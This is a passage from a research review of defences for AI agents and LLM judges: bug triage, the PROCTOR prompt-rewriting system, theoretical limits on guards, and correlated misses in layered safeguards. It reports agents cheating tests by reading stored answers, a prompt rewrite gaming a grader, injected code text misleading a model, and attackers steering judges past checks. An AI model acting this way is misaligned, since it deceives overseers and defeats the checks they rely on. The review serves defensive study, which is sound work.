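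Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, found much heavier losses on 200 warnings about Android code, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the methods they tested discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs, even though nobody was trying to steer the model. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) warns that an attacker could also put text in the code to make the model dismiss a real alert.

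In Li and colleagues' own system, EVIDENT, the model instead writes a small program that recreates the conditions around the suspicious code. A static analyser then determines whether any possible input values could cause the error. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and lost none of the 40 confirmed bugs, which is still consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 7%.

The model could hide a bug by writing a program that leaves out dangerous inputs, much as a model filling in a form can enter false values. EVIDENT therefore requires the relevant inputs to cover their full range, checks that the program reaches the suspicious code, and keeps the warning if any check fails. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't prove the program is complete.

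The methods that let GPT-5.5 decide were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall than EVIDENT. Four fifths of the warnings were false, so these methods gained more accuracy by removing additional false warnings than they lost by missing real bugs. A defender who considers a missed bug worse than an unnecessary inspection would still prefer EVIDENT.

### A layered system for rewriting prompts

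*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, a system in which fixed checks take precedence over a model's approval. PROCTOR repeatedly rewrites the prompts of agents that do work such as contract review, and keeps changes that improve their test scores. One model diagnoses the agent's failures, another drafts a change, and a third, called the Teacher, decides whether the draft is sound. A separate coordinating agent applies the changes and runs the tests.

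An early failure shows why Wahi wanted fixed checks. One model graded code from 1 to 5, and another rewrote the grader's prompt to bring the scores closer to reference scores. One rewrite deleted the grading criteria. The grader's answers no longer contained any scores, so the software recorded a 3 every time. This happened to reduce the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best.

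PROCTOR has five layers of protection:

- *A sandbox* keeps the tested agent away from stored answers.
- *Separate roles* prevent any model from both proposing and applying a change.
- *Fixed checks on each change* limit the number of edits and examples, look for instructions to use outside tools, and confirm that the prompt still produces the required format.
- *Held-out cases* stay hidden from the models that diagnose, draft and judge changes.
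- *Canary cases* are impossible for an honest agent to pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

The fixed checks and the Teacher can each reject a change, and neither can overrule the other. After applying a change, the system runs the tests again and reverses the change if the pass rate has fallen.

Over about 50 rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that passed both the fixed checks and the Teacher but then lowered the test score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three contained instructions for the agent to read files or run commands. Two contained too many examples, but these look more like false alarms because the drafting model's instructions permitted more examples than the check did. The last two were the deleted grading criteria and a canary case that an agent had passed by reading stored answers.

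The log is therefore modest evidence for the fixed checks on text. Wahi says a person caught the deleted criteria after the automatic system had accepted them, so the clearest successes are the three instructions to use tools. The reversals depended on test scores, and on some tasks a language model produced those scores. Persuasion can't affect a fixed comparison of two scores, but a change that misleads the grading model can still raise the score.

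Wahi leaves questions of meaning to the Teacher, such as whether a new instruction states a general principle or memorises a test case. A numerical limit might come from a professional standard, or the drafting model might have inferred it from three failed cases. The wording could be identical, so a fixed check on the text couldn't tell where the limit came from. Three of the 11 kinds of failure that Wahi lists have no fixed remedy. One is a judge treating a stray punctuation mark as more serious than an illegal three-year contract term.

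The best measured result concerns the sandbox. Agents that could read stored answers scored 100% on six sets of tests, while agents that could not scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Wahi also proposes splitting the judge into four roles, including one that would argue for a high score and one that would argue against it, but has not tested this. PROCTOR was not compared with a version that lacked the fixed checks, so nobody knows how much the checks improved the final prompts or how many good changes they rejected.

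### Policies that no program can decide

For some policies, no check can be right every time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that reads an output and always finishes with a verdict of "block" or "pass". An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

They prove that if a language model can produce every finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can always work out in finite time whether an output is forbidden. They also prove a matching result for monitors that watch a program's actions as it runs.

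| What the policy forbids | Can a program always decide correctly? |
|---|---|
| Text containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements about whole numbers, using addition and multiplication | No |
| Programs that would perform a harmful action if run | No |
| The same, when each program's text gives a limit on how long it can run | Yes, by running it |
| Any action on a fixed list, in a running program | Yes, if the monitor sees every action and can stop it |

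No guard program can always tell whether another program would delete a certain file. If one could, we could use it to determine whether any program P ever finishes. We would write a new program that simulates P harmlessly and deletes the file if and only if P finishes, then run the guard on the new program. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine whether every program finishes.

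Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, someone could make it exact by adding a list of those exceptions, and the policy would then be decidable. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

This limit also applies to model-based monitors, because a trained model running on a computer is a program too. Adding randomness doesn't remove the limit. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer a fixed rule to a model when both judge the same text under the same policy.

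Real language models don't quite meet the theorem's main assumption, because they stop at a maximum length. For any maximum, the forbidden outputs form a finite list, so an exact guard exists in principle. But if the policy is undecidable, no single method can produce the right guard for every maximum length. The theorem also doesn't show how often a guard will be wrong in practice.

The last row of the table is a good argument for fixed rules on actions. A monitor doesn't need to predict whether a program will try to delete a file if it can block the attempt. But this works only if the action itself is harmful. If a permitted action delivers harmful text, as with the false pressure report, the monitor has to judge the text.

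Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes a similar distinction for an assistant that sends emails and payments. A fixed rule can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, or stop all messages after the user withdraws access. But a ban on sending personal data to unapproved recipients depends on a fallible judgement about what counts as personal data. Ray also shows that checks using the same information, however they are combined, cannot reduce the false-alarm rate below a fixed minimum for each miss rate. A rule and a model together can still do better than either alone if neither is close to that limit, or if the rule uses a fact that the model lacks, such as the day's total payments.

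### How often a rule and a model miss the same attack

When either check can block, an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If their miss rates are u and v, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

uv + ρ√(u(1 − u)v(1 − v))

If the rule and the model miss independently, ρ is zero and their miss rates multiply. A positive correlation makes the pair less useful than you would expect from testing each one separately.

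Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give reason to expect such a correlation. They attacked seven chatbot safeguards separately and found that the same harmful requests tended to get past several of them. The correlations were no clearer than the correlation between two runs of the same attack on an unprotected chatbot. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered whichever safeguard was in place. Together, the safeguards also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from their separate results.

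However, only one of the seven used no model, and that one had no measurable effect on the attacks. The study therefore provides little evidence about combining a model with a rule that works.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a fixed rule and a model together on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a check should block. Yang compared a set of 174 text patterns with several language-model judges.

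| Pair of checks | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and Claude Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each Claude model missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. The patterns missed slightly more, 13.4%, but adding them to a Claude model helped much more than adding a second Claude model. A judge from another company, DeepSeek, also missed many of the same actions as the other models. This agrees with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A different kind of trained judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models made correlated errors, and that using them in sequence brought only small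 gains.

Yang also compared adding the patterns to three language-model judges with adding a fourth judge. Averaged over the four possible trios, the patterns caught 21.5 dangerous actions that the trio had failed to stop, while the fourth judge caught 5.5. These figures count a request for human review as a miss. If a person reliably handles such requests, the averages fall to 7.8 and 5.3.

A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it improved the combined system. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught no attacks that any trio of judges had missed. A defender should therefore test a new rule on the attacks that the existing checks miss.

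In one case, the patterns and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions. Six actions triggered both, so letting either check block would stop 28 harmless actions rather than 34. Shared misses, however, make the combination less effective, because harmful actions that both checks miss still go through.

Yang doesn't claim to have shown that the patterns and the models fail independently, because the data were too limited to rule out a moderate correlation. The actions came from the project that developed the patterns, and its developers had used some of these actions to adjust the patterns. The patterns missed 52.9% of a separate group of actions outside their usual coverage. Every check missed most of the dangerous actions in another team's collection, and the patterns and the models shared more misses there, though still fewer than pairs of models did.

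None of the actions came from an attacker adapting to the checks. An attacker who knows both checks could look for an action that the patterns don't cover and then try to steer the model into allowing it. A correlation near zero on ordinary test cases doesn't show how hard that would be.
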